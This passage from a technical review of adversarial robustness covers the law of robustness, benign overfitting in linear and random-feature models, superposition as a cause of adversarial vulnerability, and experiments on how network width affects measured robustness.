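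Gaussian data and points spread evenly over a sphere satisfy isoperimetry. The theorem also covers mixtures of a limited number of such distributions, even when the mixture itself does not satisfy isoperimetry. It also assumes that the parameters are not extremely large and that a small change in them changes the function only a little. Bubeck and Sellke show that the law can fail for three-layer networks if the weights can be arbitrarily large. They measure input changes in ℓ₂ and expect, but do not prove, a similar law for ℓ∞.

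The bound is nearly the best possible. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere are more than 1 apart, so a function can fit the training data with a separate bump around each input, equal to the label at the centre and falling to zero at distance 1. Storing the inputs and labels takes n(d + 1) parameters, and the Lipschitz constant does not grow with n or d. But a new input from the same sphere is also more than 1 away from every training input, so the function returns 0 for it and has only memorised the training set.

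The law also applies to pruned networks. If only s of the p parameters are non-zero, s replaces p in the bound, apart from a logarithmic factor in p. Deleting 99% of a network's weights therefore raises the bound about tenfold, provided the pruned network still fits the noise.

### Applying the law to images

Images vary along far fewer directions than they have pixels. Bubeck and Sellke hope that the law holds with an effective dimension in place of d, and consider values from 15 to 150 for MNIST. For a model with a million parameters, √(nd/p) would then be between about 1 and 3, instead of the 7 obtained from the pixel count, and a smooth fit would need roughly one to ten million parameters.

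Bubeck and Sellke compare this range with MNIST networks that Mądry and colleagues had trained adversarially. Robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to about 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at three million. The same reasoning gives 10 to 100 billion parameters for ImageNet, while the robustly trained networks of the time had 100 million to a billion. Bubeck and Sellke call the comparison "highly speculative", partly because the law is about training error and the Lipschitz constant, whereas the experiments measured robust accuracy on test images.

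The noise level is another difficulty. The theorem needs some noise, since without it a small model might happen to contain a smooth function that classifies everything correctly, but few MNIST images have wrong labels. Bubeck and Sellke tentatively treat as noise the couple of per cent of images that good models get wrong.

Later work relaxes the assumptions about the data. In *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022) prove that the Lipschitz constant must be at least of order √(n/p) for any distribution of inputs within a bounded region. For MNIST and a million parameters this is only about 0.24, so it hardly constrains the model. They also prove a worst-case lower bound of order n^(1/d), which holds however large the model is. With 60,000 examples, n^(1/d) is about 3 in ten dimensions and about 1.01 in 784. With many examples in few dimensions, inputs with different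 labels can lie so close together that no model can fit them smoothly, however many parameters it has. In *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, Peter (2026) extends the original law to inputs with heavier tails than a Gaussian, to models with several outputs and to training examples that depend on one another.

### Surplus neurons in two-layer networks

A two-layer network with m neurons has about md parameters, so √(nd/p) becomes √(n/m), and a smooth fit needs about one neuron per training example. In *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, Shmalo (2026) proves this up to a logarithmic factor for ReLU networks with weights of any size.

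The proof counts kinks, the places where the slope of the network's output changes, instead of parameters. They occur at the planes in input space where ReLU neurons switch on. An L-Lipschitz function can't change slope by more than 2L at such a plane. Kinks on different planes can't cancel each other, because most points on one plane lie on none of the others. (This fails in two dimensions for inputs on a circle, where a plane meets the circle at only two points.) The Lipschitz constant therefore limits the size of every kink, however large the original weights are.

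The bound therefore counts duplicate neurons as one, since ten neurons that share a plane add only one kink to the function. A neuron that never switches on within the data region adds no kink. Surplus neurons that leave the function unchanged cannot provide the extra capacity that a smooth fit requires, and they cannot make the function more sensitive. Parameter count alone therefore overstates what a network with many redundant neurons can do.

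### From steepness to distance

The Lipschitz constant measures a function's steepest slope anywhere in input space, which may occur far from typical inputs. Bubeck and Sellke point out that a function can fit the data while its average squared gradient is exponentially small. A large Lipschitz constant therefore doesn't show that typical inputs are easy to attack.

von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, replace the Lipschitz constant with the average ℓ₂ distance from an input to the nearest point where the predicted class changes. If a classifier with p parameters fits its training labels better than the noise should allow, this distance is at most of order √(p/(nd)) or 1/√d, whichever is larger. With as many parameters as examples, both expressions equal 1/√d, or about 0.036 for images of 784 pixels. That is also the order of distance at which a gradient step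 flips the predictions of random and lazily trained networks. A distance that does not shrink as d grows requires about nd parameters. In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, stability rose with network width.

When all inputs come from one isoperimetric distribution, the distance to the decision boundary is nearly the same for almost all of them, because it is a smooth function of the input. If this distance is much larger than 1/√d, nearly all inputs must lie on the same side of the boundary. The classifier can then fit varied training labels only through small exceptions around individual training examples, much like Bubeck and Sellke's bumps. A useful classifier can have a large average distance only if the data form separate clusters, for instance one for each class. Von Berg and colleagues note that their framework extends to such mixtures.

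### Exponentially many parameters

*Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2022) proves that robustness on new inputs can require a number of parameters that grows exponentially with the input dimension, even when a straight line (or its higher-dimensional equivalent) separates the classes perfectly. The number also grows exponentially in Li and Li's worst case.

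The construction starts with a grid of widely spaced points in the first d − 1 coordinates. The last coordinate is slightly above one half for points in one class and slightly below it for the other, and the classes follow no pattern across the grid. A linear classifier that uses only the last coordinate gets every point right, but the offset is so small that an attacker can reverse it. A robust classifier has to ignore the last coordinate and memorise the class of each grid point separately. This is possible in principle because the grid points are too far apart for an attacker to move one onto another.

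With five positions per coordinate and d = 10, there are 5⁹ points, or about two million, whose labels the network must store. With d = 784, the number of points has 548 digits. The number of arbitrary labels a network can store grows only polynomially with its parameters, so the network has to be exponentially large. Li, Jin and colleagues show that this holds even if a constant share of errors is allowed. If the data lie on a manifold of k dimensions, the required number of parameters grows exponentially with k instead of d, up to logarithmic factors.

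By contrast, about nd parameters are enough to classify the training examples robustly, as in Li and Li's analysis. The exponential requirement is again a worst case. Classes of photographs are unlikely to be scattered as arbitrarily as the labels on the grid.

### Noise spread over many weak directions

Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, prove that an over-parametrised model can predict almost perfectly on ordinary inputs and still be extremely easy to attack. In their introduction, they cite Rice and colleagues and Wu and colleagues, among others, as evidence that more capacity makes networks less robust, but in both of those studies suitably trained wider networks were more robust. Hao and Zhang's theorem does not depend on either study.

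The setting is linear regression with more features than examples, where many weight vectors fit every label exactly. The minimum-norm interpolator is the exact fit whose weight vector has the smallest ℓ₂ length, and gradient descent reaches it when the weights start at zero. The true relationship is also linear, with weights of fixed size, so a robust predictor exists.

The data vary strongly along a few directions and weakly along many others. In the weak directions, different training examples' components are almost perpendicular, so the interpolator can correct for the noise in one label with a small set of weights that barely affects its predictions for the other examples. A new input is also almost perpendicular to the training examples in these directions, so the corrections barely affect its prediction. An attacker, however, can change the prediction by moving the input along the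 sum of the corrections.

To illustrate the size of the effect, suppose there are 1,000 training examples and one strong direction with variance 1 and true weight 1. Another 100,000 weak directions have no effect on the true label. Each has variance 0.00001, so the weak part of each example has length about 1. The label noise has variance 0.25, or a typical size of 0.5.

Fitting one label's noise then takes a correction of length about 0.5. The 1,000 corrections are almost perpendicular, so together they have length 0.5 × √1,000, or about 16. On new inputs, they add a squared error of about 0.0025, or a typical error of 0.05. But an attack of length 0.1 can move the prediction by about 1.6, while it would move the true function by at most 0.1.

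In general, if the weak directions have total variance T, the squared length of the corrections is about nσ²/T. The squared error they add on ordinary inputs is about nσ²/R, where R is the effective number of weak directions. Hao and Zhang assume that R grows faster than n, that σ² is much larger than T/n, and that the strong directions meet some further conditions. Then, as n grows, the error on ordinary inputs falls to zero, while the error under attack grows without limit for any fixed ℓ₂ budget.

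Without label noise, this vulnerability disappears, because the interpolator is then the projection of the true weights onto the span of the training examples, and a projection is never longer than the original. With noise, training creates the harmful weights from zero to fit it, whereas in Melamed and colleagues' theorem the harmful weights are left over from initialisation.

### The trade-off in ridge regression

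Ridge regression adds a penalty of λ times the squared length of the weights to the training error, so it no longer fits the labels exactly. In the example, setting λ = 0.03 reduces the effect of an attack of length 0.1 on the prediction from 1.6 to about 0.11. It also reduces the squared error on ordinary inputs from about 0.0028 to 0.0011. The penalty shrinks the fitted noise about thirtyfold but the weight on the strong direction by only 3%.

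This works because the whole signal lies in one strong direction. Hao and Zhang's second theorem covers data whose signal is spread over many directions of slowly decreasing strength. A penalty that removes the fitted noise then also removes some of the signal. Write E(λ) for the error on ordinary inputs, A(λ) for the error under an attack of length α, and θ for the true weights. Under their conditions, as n grows,

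E(λ) / (‖θ‖² · E(0)) + A(λ) / α² → ∞ for every λ ≥ 0

So if the weights have a fixed size, either the error under attack grows without limit, or the ratio of the ordinary error to the interpolator's does. But the interpolator's ordinary error, E(0), falls to zero, so an estimator's error could be many times larger than E(0) and still fall to zero, though more slowly. The theorem therefore rules out combining robustness with the fastest improvement in accuracy, but leaves open whether a ridge model can be both robust and reasonably accurate.

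The trade-off can also disappear if the variances or the true weights fall off quickly, because a model can then keep only the most important directions and be both accurate and robust. Hao and Zhang object that practitioners don't usually know which directions to keep.

### The attack norm and the scale of the features

Ribeiro and Schön (2022), in *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks*, show that adding features can make the same kind of model either easier or harder to attack. They first prove that the expected squared error under an attack of size δ is between one and two times

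ordinary squared error + δ² · ‖weights‖²

As with leftover weights, the relevant norm is the ℓ₂ length of the weight vector for ℓ₂ attacks and the sum of the weights' absolute values for ℓ∞ attacks.

Suppose the m features are independent with variance 1, and the model is again the minimum-norm interpolator. As m grows, the interpolator spreads the fit over more features, so its weights get smaller. The ℓ₂ norm of the weights falls roughly like 1/√m, but the sum of their absolute values stays about the same because there are more of them.

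The result changes if the features get smaller as their number grows. Dividing them by √m keeps the typical length of an input constant, and dividing them by √(log m) keeps its typical largest coordinate constant. The weights have to grow by the same factor to make the same predictions:

| Features divided by | Length of the weights (ℓ₂ attacks) | Sum of the weights' sizes (ℓ∞ attacks) |
|---|---|---|
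| 1 (no change) | falls like 1/√m | about constant |
| √(log m) | falls like √(log m / m) | grows like √(log m) |
| √m | about constant | grows like √m |

The last column rests partly on a conjecture about random projections, which Ribeiro and Schön support with simulations. In the bottom row, the squared error under an ℓ∞ attack grows in proportion to the number of features. Ribeiro and Schön note that influential examples of vulnerability in high dimensions combine ℓ∞ attacks with features scaled to keep the ℓ₂ length constant, often without making this explicit.

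That growth can occur without overfitting. In one of their examples, each of the m features is a faint, noisy copy of the label, and the best possible predictor gives each a weight of 1/√m. Averaging cancels the noise, so the ordinary squared error is only 1/m. But the weights sum to √m, so small changes to many features add up, as in the cat classifier. With 10,000 features, an attacker who changes each one by 0.01 can move the prediction by 1.

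In simulations with features divided by √m, the sum of the weights' absolute values grew with m under ridge regression, but not under the lasso, which penalises that sum directly, or under adversarial training against ℓ∞ attacks.

However, adversarial training with a very small budget may change nothing. Ribeiro, Zachariah and Schön (2022), in *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression*, prove that adversarial training in over-parametrised linear regression returns exactly the minimum-norm interpolator until the budget passes a threshold. For ℓ₂ attacks, this is the solution Hao and Zhang show to be vulnerable. In the example with 1,000 training points, the threshold is about 0.01.

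### Adversarial training with random features

In a linear model, the number of parameters can't change without changing the input dimension. *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training* (Hassani and Javanmard, 2024) avoids this by studying a two-layer network whose first layer has N fixed random neurons. Training adjusts only the N output weights, so the number of trained parameters can vary while the input dimension d stays the same.

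Hassani and Javanmard study a network whose inputs are Gaussian with variance 1 in each coordinate. The label is a linear function of the input with a weight vector of length 1, plus noise of variance τ². The network trains adversarially on n examples, with the squared loss and an ℓ₂ budget of ε. They derive an exact formula for its error under attack as N, n and d grow in fixed proportion. The formula closely matched simulations with d = 100 and n = 300.

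When ε is close to zero, the error shows double descent and is lowest for an infinitely wide network. Attacks change this in several ways:

- With three examples per input coordinate, no label noise and ε up to 0.5, the error is lowest at a finite width with more neurons than examples. Widening the network further makes it less robust. With τ² = 0.5, the same happens for ε up to 0.05.
- With ε of 1 or more, the error rises to a peak at some N greater than n and then falls. It never gets below the error of a model that always outputs zero.
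- With ε = 0.1 and many examples per coordinate, more neurons can hurt even sooner. In one setting with at least ten examples per coordinate, the error was lowest with fewer neurons than examples. In another, with 100 or 1,000 examples per coordinate, it rose over the whole range plotted.

An attack with ε = 1 is extreme in this setting, although it is small compared with the typical input length of √d. The true function's outputs typically vary by about 1, and moving the input by 1 can change the output by up to 1. Such an attack can therefore cancel a typical signal completely, which makes always predicting zero a reasonable strategy. The results for small ε are more relevant to the claim about surplus parameters, because a useful robust predictor still exists when ε is small.

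These results are the clearest theoretical case in which more parameters reduce robustness while the inputs stay the same. The models are adversarially trained, so a lack of defence alone does not explain the harm. But the first layer is not trained and the target is linear, so extra neurons do little beyond letting the network fit the training set more closely. The formula does not cover networks in which every layer is trained.

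### The existence of a robust fit and its selection by training

The law of robustness and the theorem by Li, Jin and colleagues concern what a model can represent. If the model is too small, none of its parameter settings gives a robust fit. Hao and Zhang, and Hassani and Javanmard, analyse the solution that a training method reaches. A large model can contain a robust solution that training does not reach, so theorems of both kinds can be true of the same model. The law's lower bound on sensitivity is also compatible with the upper bound by Wu and colleagues, because a network's actual sensitivity can lie anywhere between the two.

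In linear regression, though, poor selection does not explain the vulnerability. A linear model's Lipschitz constant is the ℓ₂ length of its weight vector, so the minimum-norm interpolator is the smoothest exact fit available. A linear model has one parameter per input coordinate, so p = d and √(nd/p) is √n however many features there are. In the example, multiplying by the noise factor gives 0.5 × √1,000, or about 16, which is also the length of the corrections. Adding features to a linear model never brings it closer to the nd parameters that the law requires. Hao and Zhang's result is therefore what the law would predict, although they present it as disproving a conjecture, suggested by the law, that over-parametrisation with harmless overfitting should help robustness.

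Which fit training selects matters in Hao and Zhang's theorem about two-layer ReLU networks. The theorem assumes lazy training, fewer examples (n) than input coordinates (d), and a number of neurons that grows faster than d². Such a network has far more than nd parameters, so the law allows a smooth fit. Shmalo constructs one with only 2n neurons for well-separated data in many dimensions. Yet in Hao and Zhang's setting, gradient descent reaches a solution whose ordinary error falls to zero while its error under attack grows without limit. Gradient descent finds the fit that changes the parameters least, which need not be the fit least sensitive to the input.

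Hassani and Javanmard discuss the apparent conflict with the law. For attacks of the size they consider, the law requires only that the number of neurons grow in proportion to the number of examples, and their networks meet this condition. The law also covers only models whose training error is below the noise level. A robust model may do better with some training error, and a small model that allows this error can have a small Lipschitz constant.

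The vulnerability that Hao and Zhang describe also comes from fitting noise. Bubeck and Sellke remark that stopping training once the error reaches the noise level avoids the law's conclusion, and cite early stopping by Rice and colleagues as practical support. Early stopping also protects the extremely wide networks analysed in *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks*. So many parameters let a model fit noise, but how much it fits depends on the training method and when training stops.

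Even a smooth fit to noisy labels does not guarantee robust predictions. Bubeck and Sellke called the link between the law and robust error on new data a "fantastic open problem", and *Does Order Matter* works out part of it. Suppose a model has an ordinary training error of E and a Lipschitz constant of L. An attack of length ρ can raise its mean squared training error to at most

(√E + Lρ)²

The error on new data is at least σ², with or without an attack. If the labels are coin flips between 1 and −1, σ² is 1. A model that fits these labels exactly with L = 2 has an error of at most 0.04 on its training data under attacks of length 0.1, but at least 1 on new data. A model with enough parameters to fit noise smoothly can therefore have almost no error under attack on its training data and still fail on new data, as in robust overfitting.

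## Features that share neurons as a rival explanation

Goibert and colleagues attribute adversarial vulnerability to capacity that a network does not need. A rival explanation is that a network has too few neurons for all the features it represents, so features share neurons, and an attacker can use some features to disturb others. If so, wider networks should be harder to attack.

A network can have surplus parameters and still have too few neurons, because doubling the width of every layer roughly quadruples the weights but only doubles the neurons. Shortages of neurons also look common in practice. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) points out that ResNet-18 has to distinguish ImageNet's 1,000 classes using a list of 512 numbers. The language model Llama 3 8B chooses between more than 128,000 tokens using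 a list of 4,096.

### Superposition and interference

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as a colour or a dog's snout. Researchers commonly assume that each feature corresponds to a direction in a layer's activation space, and that the activations move further in that direction when the feature is stronger. A layer with n neurons can have only n perpendicular directions, but it can have exponentially many that are almost perpendicular. This lets it represent more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. Activating one feature then also slightly activates others, which is called interference.

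*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small networks use superposition when features are sparse, meaning absent from most inputs. Elhage and colleagues trained a network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, it stored only the two most important ones, at right angles. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Sparse features rarely occur together, so they rarely interfere with one another on ordinary inputs.

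An example with three features and two neurons shows what an attacker gains. Suppose the features have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71), and strengths a₁, a₂ and a₃. The network measures a feature by multiplying the activations by its direction and adding up, which for the third feature gives

a₃ + 0.71a₁ + 0.71a₂

Suppose also that the network ignores any reading below 0.8. If an ordinary input contains only the first feature, at strength 1, the third feature's reading is 0.71 and the network correctly ignores it. An attacker who sets the first two features to 0.6 each raises the reading to 0.85, and the network treats the third feature as present although its strength is zero. With a separate neuron for each feature, the attacker would have to raise the third feature itself to 0.8.

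With more features, each one can contribute less to the total change in a target feature's reading. If 1,000 features each overlap with the target by 0.05, changing each of them by 0.01 in the right direction moves the target's reading by 0.5. This is the same arithmetic as for the cat classifier, with features in place of pixels.

The effect of width follows from the geometry if the number of features, k, stays the same as the network grows. When the features have equal length and are spread evenly over n dimensions, with k at least n, the squares of one feature's overlaps with all k features (itself included) add up to k/n. An ℓ₂ change of length 1 in the feature strengths can therefore move the reading of one feature by up to √(k/n). For 100 features, this maximum is about 2.2 in 20 dimensions, 1.6 in 40 and 1 in 100, after which extra width makes no difference.

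### Toy networks with more or less superposition

Elhage and colleagues also attacked their toy networks. As they made the features sparser and superposition appeared, vulnerability more than tripled, closely following the number of features per dimension. They thought it very unclear how far such results generalise to real networks.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) extended this experiment and argued that superposition may even be the main cause of adversarial examples. They trained 30 networks to compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and reconstruct them. Across the networks, the share of inputs containing each feature ranged from 100% down to 10%. The attack added a little noise and took one gradient step, with an ℓ₂ budget of 10% of the typical input length. Vulnerability again rose with superposition, except for a dip where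 the features formed opposite pairs.

All 30 networks had the same width, so the experiment shows the effect of sparser data, not of additional neurons. Sparser data also changes the inputs under attack. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should, if anything, make their networks look more robust, because fewer active features switch on fewer ReLU neurons. The number of features is another possible confounder, since a network that represents more features may give an attacker more of them to use, whether or not they share neurons.

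Stevinson and colleagues varied the width as well. In their synthetic task, each input coordinate is evidence for one class, and the correct class is the one with the most evidence. A linear network compresses the input into a few hidden units before scoring the classes. The correct class of a perturbed input is easy to recompute, so an attack counts as successful only if it changes the prediction without changing the correct class. With one hidden unit per class, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded.

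The next table gives robust accuracy at a perturbation budget of 0.2:

| Hidden units | 1 class per unit | 2 classes per unit | 3 classes per unit | 4 classes per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Each row varies the number of classes, which changes the task, so comparing the two rows comes closer to showing the effect of width. Robust accuracy is 11.1% with eight classes and two hidden units, and 87.2% with ten classes and five hidden units. The number of classes alone does not explain this difference, because the second network has more classes to represent. In this task, then, a shortage of hidden units makes a network much easier to attack.

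Stevinson and colleagues also derive the best attack direction from how the class directions overlap, and PGD's perturbations matched it with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97 (1 is a perfect match). This is weaker evidence than it looks, because PGD follows gradients, and in a linear network the best direction is the gradient of the gap between two scores. PGD should therefore find that direction whether or not features interfere. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, reached a similarity of 0.55 in the largest network tested.

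The arrangement of the features matters as well as their number. Suppose three classes share two dimensions, with the directions in the earlier example, and the attacker wants to change the prediction from the first class to the second. The third direction lies midway between the other two, so changing the third class's input does not help. If the third direction is (0.71, −0.71) instead, lowering that input does help, and the same ℓ₂ budget reduces the gap between the first two classes' scores by about 40% more.

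This dependence on arrangement could explain why an attack designed for one network often fools another. When Stevinson and colleagues made the inputs strongly correlated, separately trained networks arranged their features in nearly the same way, and 98% of attacks transferred between them. With uncorrelated inputs, the arrangements differed and only 5% transferred. Leftover weights are random and differ between networks, so attacks that relied on them alone should rarely transfer.

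### Image classifiers with a narrow last layer

Stevinson and colleagues then tested vision transformers on CIFAR-10, inserting a layer of 2, 3, 5 or 10 neurons just before the ten class scores. They used only the final weights to predict how an attack that changed the predicted class from, for example, truck to car would shift the scores of the other eight classes. They compared these predictions with the shifts caused by PGD attacks at a perturbation budget of 2/255.

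| Neurons in the inserted layer | Average overlap between class directions | Correlation between predicted and actual shifts | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

Interference strongly shapes the attacks when the layer is narrow. But widening the layer fivefold removes most of the overlap and raises robust accuracy by only 2.3 points, while natural accuracy rises by more than 30. Among images that the networks classified correctly, the attack left about 20% of predictions unchanged when the layer had two neurons and about 15% when it had ten, though the images that the narrow network classified correctly may have been easier. Stevinson and colleagues take the flat robust accuracy as a sign that the vulnerability does not come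 from reduced capacity in general. It also counts against interference in this layer as the main reason these networks are easy to attack, since attacks succeed almost as often with most of the overlap gone. Interference in earlier layers, which the experiment did not widen, could still contribute.

A wide layer may also use only a few of its dimensions. In networks without the inserted layer, Stevinson and colleagues raised weight decay from 0.1 to 2.0. The number of dimensions that carried 95% of the variation fell from 29 to 6, out of 384, and the correlation between predicted and actual shifts rose from 0.14 to 0.79. They suggest that ordinary regularisation may create vulnerabilities in this way. If leftover weights are the problem, weight decay should help, so the two explanations also differ on its effect. These measurements describe the attacks but don't show whether more of them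 succeeded.

Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable but is not necessary. They expect it to matter most where capacity is tight. Attackers use whichever weakness needs the smallest perturbation, and when capacity is less tight, that may be a weakness other than superposition.

### Adversarial training and superposition

If interference between features makes networks vulnerable, adversarial training should reduce it, as it did in Gorton and Lewis's toy networks. Adversarially trained networks stored fewer features per dimension, and in the pair Gorton and Lewis compared, average interference was about twice as high in the ordinary network as in its robust counterpart.

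Nobody can count the features in a real image network directly, so Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rebuild a layer's activations from a few entries in a large dictionary of features. They applied them to ResNet18 networks trained on ImageNet with ℓ₂ budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5. With the same number of active features, the autoencoders rebuilt the activations of more robust networks more accurately. PGD images activated about 351 features in the last stage of the network, compared with 126 for unmodified images.

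Both findings fit the superposition account, but neither shows that superposition causes the vulnerability. Gorton and Lewis could not change superposition in a real network to see whether robustness changed with it. As with Goibert and colleagues' detection results, the changed activations may be a by-product of a successful attack. The autoencoder may need more features to describe the changed activations because it was trained on ordinary images.

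*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) suggests that a network could become robust by dropping non-robust features, with less superposition as a side effect rather than the cause. Non-robust features are patterns that help to predict the class but that a small perturbation can change. Ordinary networks rely partly on them. Adversarial training makes a network abandon them, which leaves fewer features to store and so less superposition. However, the abandoned features had more interference on average than the retained ones, so interference may be part of what makes a feature non-robust.

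Adversarial training does not always reduce superposition. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) estimates how many neurons a layer would need to represent its features without interference, and compares that with the number it has. Adversarial training increased the number of features the network represented when the task was simple relative to the network's capacity, but reduced it when the task was demanding. A simple version of the superposition account predicts a reduction in both cases.

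### The argument over narrow networks

Critics have also tested this explanation by comparing networks of different shapes. If narrow layers force features to share neurons, a deep, narrow network should be easier to attack than a shallow, wide one with the same number of parameters, but Huang and colleagues (2022) found the opposite. Defenders reply that this prediction does not follow from superposition, because two networks that learn the same features with the same total number of neurons may have about the same amount of superposition. Critics answer that a narrower layer has to pack more information into each neuron to carry the same total.

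The disagreement is partly about whether superposition is a property of a single layer or of a whole network. Experiments that change depth and width together cannot settle this, because a deeper network also processes its input in more steps and may learn different features.

Stevinson and colleagues point to a similar difficulty with scale. Larger language models have more dimensions, but they also seem to represent more features, because internet text contains many rare concepts worth learning. If the number of features grows as fast as the number of neurons, a larger model may have as much interference as a smaller one.

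### Neurons with one main job

Much of the early support for the idea that networks are short of neurons came from neurons that seemed to respond to unrelated things. A well-known neuron in InceptionV1, an early image network, responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in the essay "Neural Networks Are Already Clean" that researchers had misread such cases. The essay, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes at length in *I Can See Everything*, describes the InceptionV1 neuron as a detector of V shapes. Other neurons start with one concept and add related ones, such as a language-model neuron that responds to "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself".

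Cammarata's preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B treated each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About 90% of these had one main function, around 7% had two related functions, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that about 70% of 500 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older model, had one main meaning. A 2023 effort had interpreted only 1.7% of that model's neurons. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind objects that Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) partly supports Cammarata's findings. Using a different method, it found that individual neurons describe a language model's computations as sparsely as the features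 of sparse autoencoders do.

These findings weaken the case for superposition, since neurons that mix concepts were a main reason for believing in it. They do not refute it as an explanation of adversarial examples. Superposition concerns the number of features and the angles between their directions, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that neuron labels establish neither. Features can also be crowded in parts of a network where single neurons have no special role, such as the list of 4,096 numbers from which Llama 3 8B chooses its next token.

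An attacker can also exploit responses too weak to affect the label an audit gives a neuron. A neuron that responds strongly to one concept and very weakly to a thousand others mainly represents the first, but the weak responses could add up under attack, as in the calculation with overlaps of 0.05. The audits tried to identify what neurons represent and did not test how easily an attacker could change their activations.

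A neuron can represent several features even when the network has enough neurons to give every feature its own. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes work by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) on such networks. Random starting weights can assign several features to the same neuron, and training may leave them there. Features can therefore interfere with one another even when the network has spare neurons.

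### Adding width while everything else stays fixed

Widening a network while keeping the task, data and training procedure the same would best separate the two explanations. If surplus parameters give attackers more to use, robustness should fall as more are added. If the problem is features sharing dimensions, robustness should rise until they no longer need to share, and then level off.

A rise in robustness with width would be evidence against surplus parameters as the main cause of vulnerability. It would not establish superposition as the cause, because the law of robustness also predicts that larger networks can fit noisy data more smoothly. The researcher would also have to check that the overlap between features fell as robustness rose, and that the wider network had not learned more features. Stevinson and colleagues' synthetic task allows these checks because its features are known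 in advance. In their vision transformers, overlap in the widened layer fell sharply, but robust accuracy hardly changed.

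## Measured robustness at different model sizes

Gupta and colleagues came close to running this experiment. They took three kinds of network, built ten versions of each that differed only in width, and trained all ten in the same way on the same images. The narrowest versions were under-parametrised, and the widest had more capacity than they needed. They did not measure how much features overlapped, so their results show the direction of width's effect on robustness but can't explain it.

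### Ordinary training

The researchers trained a fully connected network and a convolutional network to classify MNIST digits, and a residual network to classify CIFAR-10 images, all without adversarial training. They trained each network for 1,000 epochs and kept the version with the best accuracy on held-out images. They then attacked that version with PGD at a range of perturbation budgets and plotted its error rate against the budget.

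For all three kinds of network, the wide versions made far fewer errors under attack than the narrow ones. This held for both ℓ₂ and ℓ∞ perturbations, and AutoAttack gave the same pattern. Part of the advantage arises because wider networks also classified more unmodified images correctly. But Gupta and colleagues report that extra width kept improving accuracy under attack after it had stopped improving accuracy on unmodified images.

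Each network's error rate comes from the same 1,000 images. An error rate near 50% has a margin of error of about three percentage points, which is small enough to tell the narrowest network from the widest but not to rank neighbouring sizes. MNIST and CIFAR-10 are also small, easy datasets by current standards. Without adversarial training, a wide network is more robust than a narrow one but still not robust. Sehwag and colleagues attacked an ordinarily trained VGG16 at 8/255, and it got every image wrong.

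All the networks were trained with weight decay, which shrinks weights left over from initialisation. The experiment therefore shows that extra width does not reduce robustness under a common training recipe. Without weight decay, the leftover weights might still reduce it.

### How a failed attack can favour large networks

Earlier comparisons of this kind had relied on PGD without checking that the attack worked. Using PGD, Mądry and colleagues found that wider networks tend to be more robust. Borji (2022) replicated the finding in *Overparametrization improves robustness against adversarial attacks*, adding that extra parameters may be necessary for robustness but are probably not enough without better architectures.

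A hypothetical example shows how a large network could falsely appear more robust than a small one. Suppose that each network can be fooled by an allowed perturbation on 80% of the test images. The PGD attack finds such a perturbation for all of those images on the small network, but gets stuck on half of them on the large one. Measured robust accuracy is then 20% for the small network and 60% for the large one, although the true figure is 20% for both.

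PGD may get stuck more often on large networks because they are more likely to reach the extreme confidence at which this happens. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, it can lower its loss further just by making all its scores larger, which makes it more confident. A small network that still gets some training examples wrong benefits less from larger scores, because they also increase the loss on those examples.

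AutoAttack is one safeguard against failed gradient attacks, because one of its four attacks needs no gradients. Gupta and colleagues also used Indicators of Attack Failure, a software package by Pintor and colleagues that checks for six known signs that a gradient attack has gone wrong. It found none, so the wide networks' advantage is unlikely to come from a faulty attack.

Other studies found larger networks to be less robust. Failed attacks make a network look more robust than it is, so they could explain this result only if they were more common on the small networks. More likely, the studies addressed different questions. Among those that Gupta and colleagues list as finding larger networks less robust, one from 1993 is about the sensitivity of multilayer networks to small input changes. Another, by Sagawa and colleagues, found that over-parametrised networks rely more on misleading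 cues such as the background of a photograph, a weakness that involves no attacker. Several others studied adversarially trained networks.

### Sensitivity estimates

Gupta and colleagues also estimated each network's Lipschitz constant from above and from below. For the upper estimate, they multiplied the constants of the layers. For the lower one, they calculated how steeply the gap between any two class scores changes at every test image and at 100 noisy copies of each, and kept the steepest slope. The true constant is at least as large as that slope.

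In the fully connected and residual networks, the lower estimate fell as robust accuracy rose, so the more robust networks were also less sensitive near real images. The convolutional networks did not show this pattern. One possible explanation is that the wider ones had larger margins, since the safe distance around an image depends on the margin as well as the slope. The upper estimate did not meaningfully decrease with size in any of the three types of network, but this is weak evidence because the upper estimate is usually far too large.

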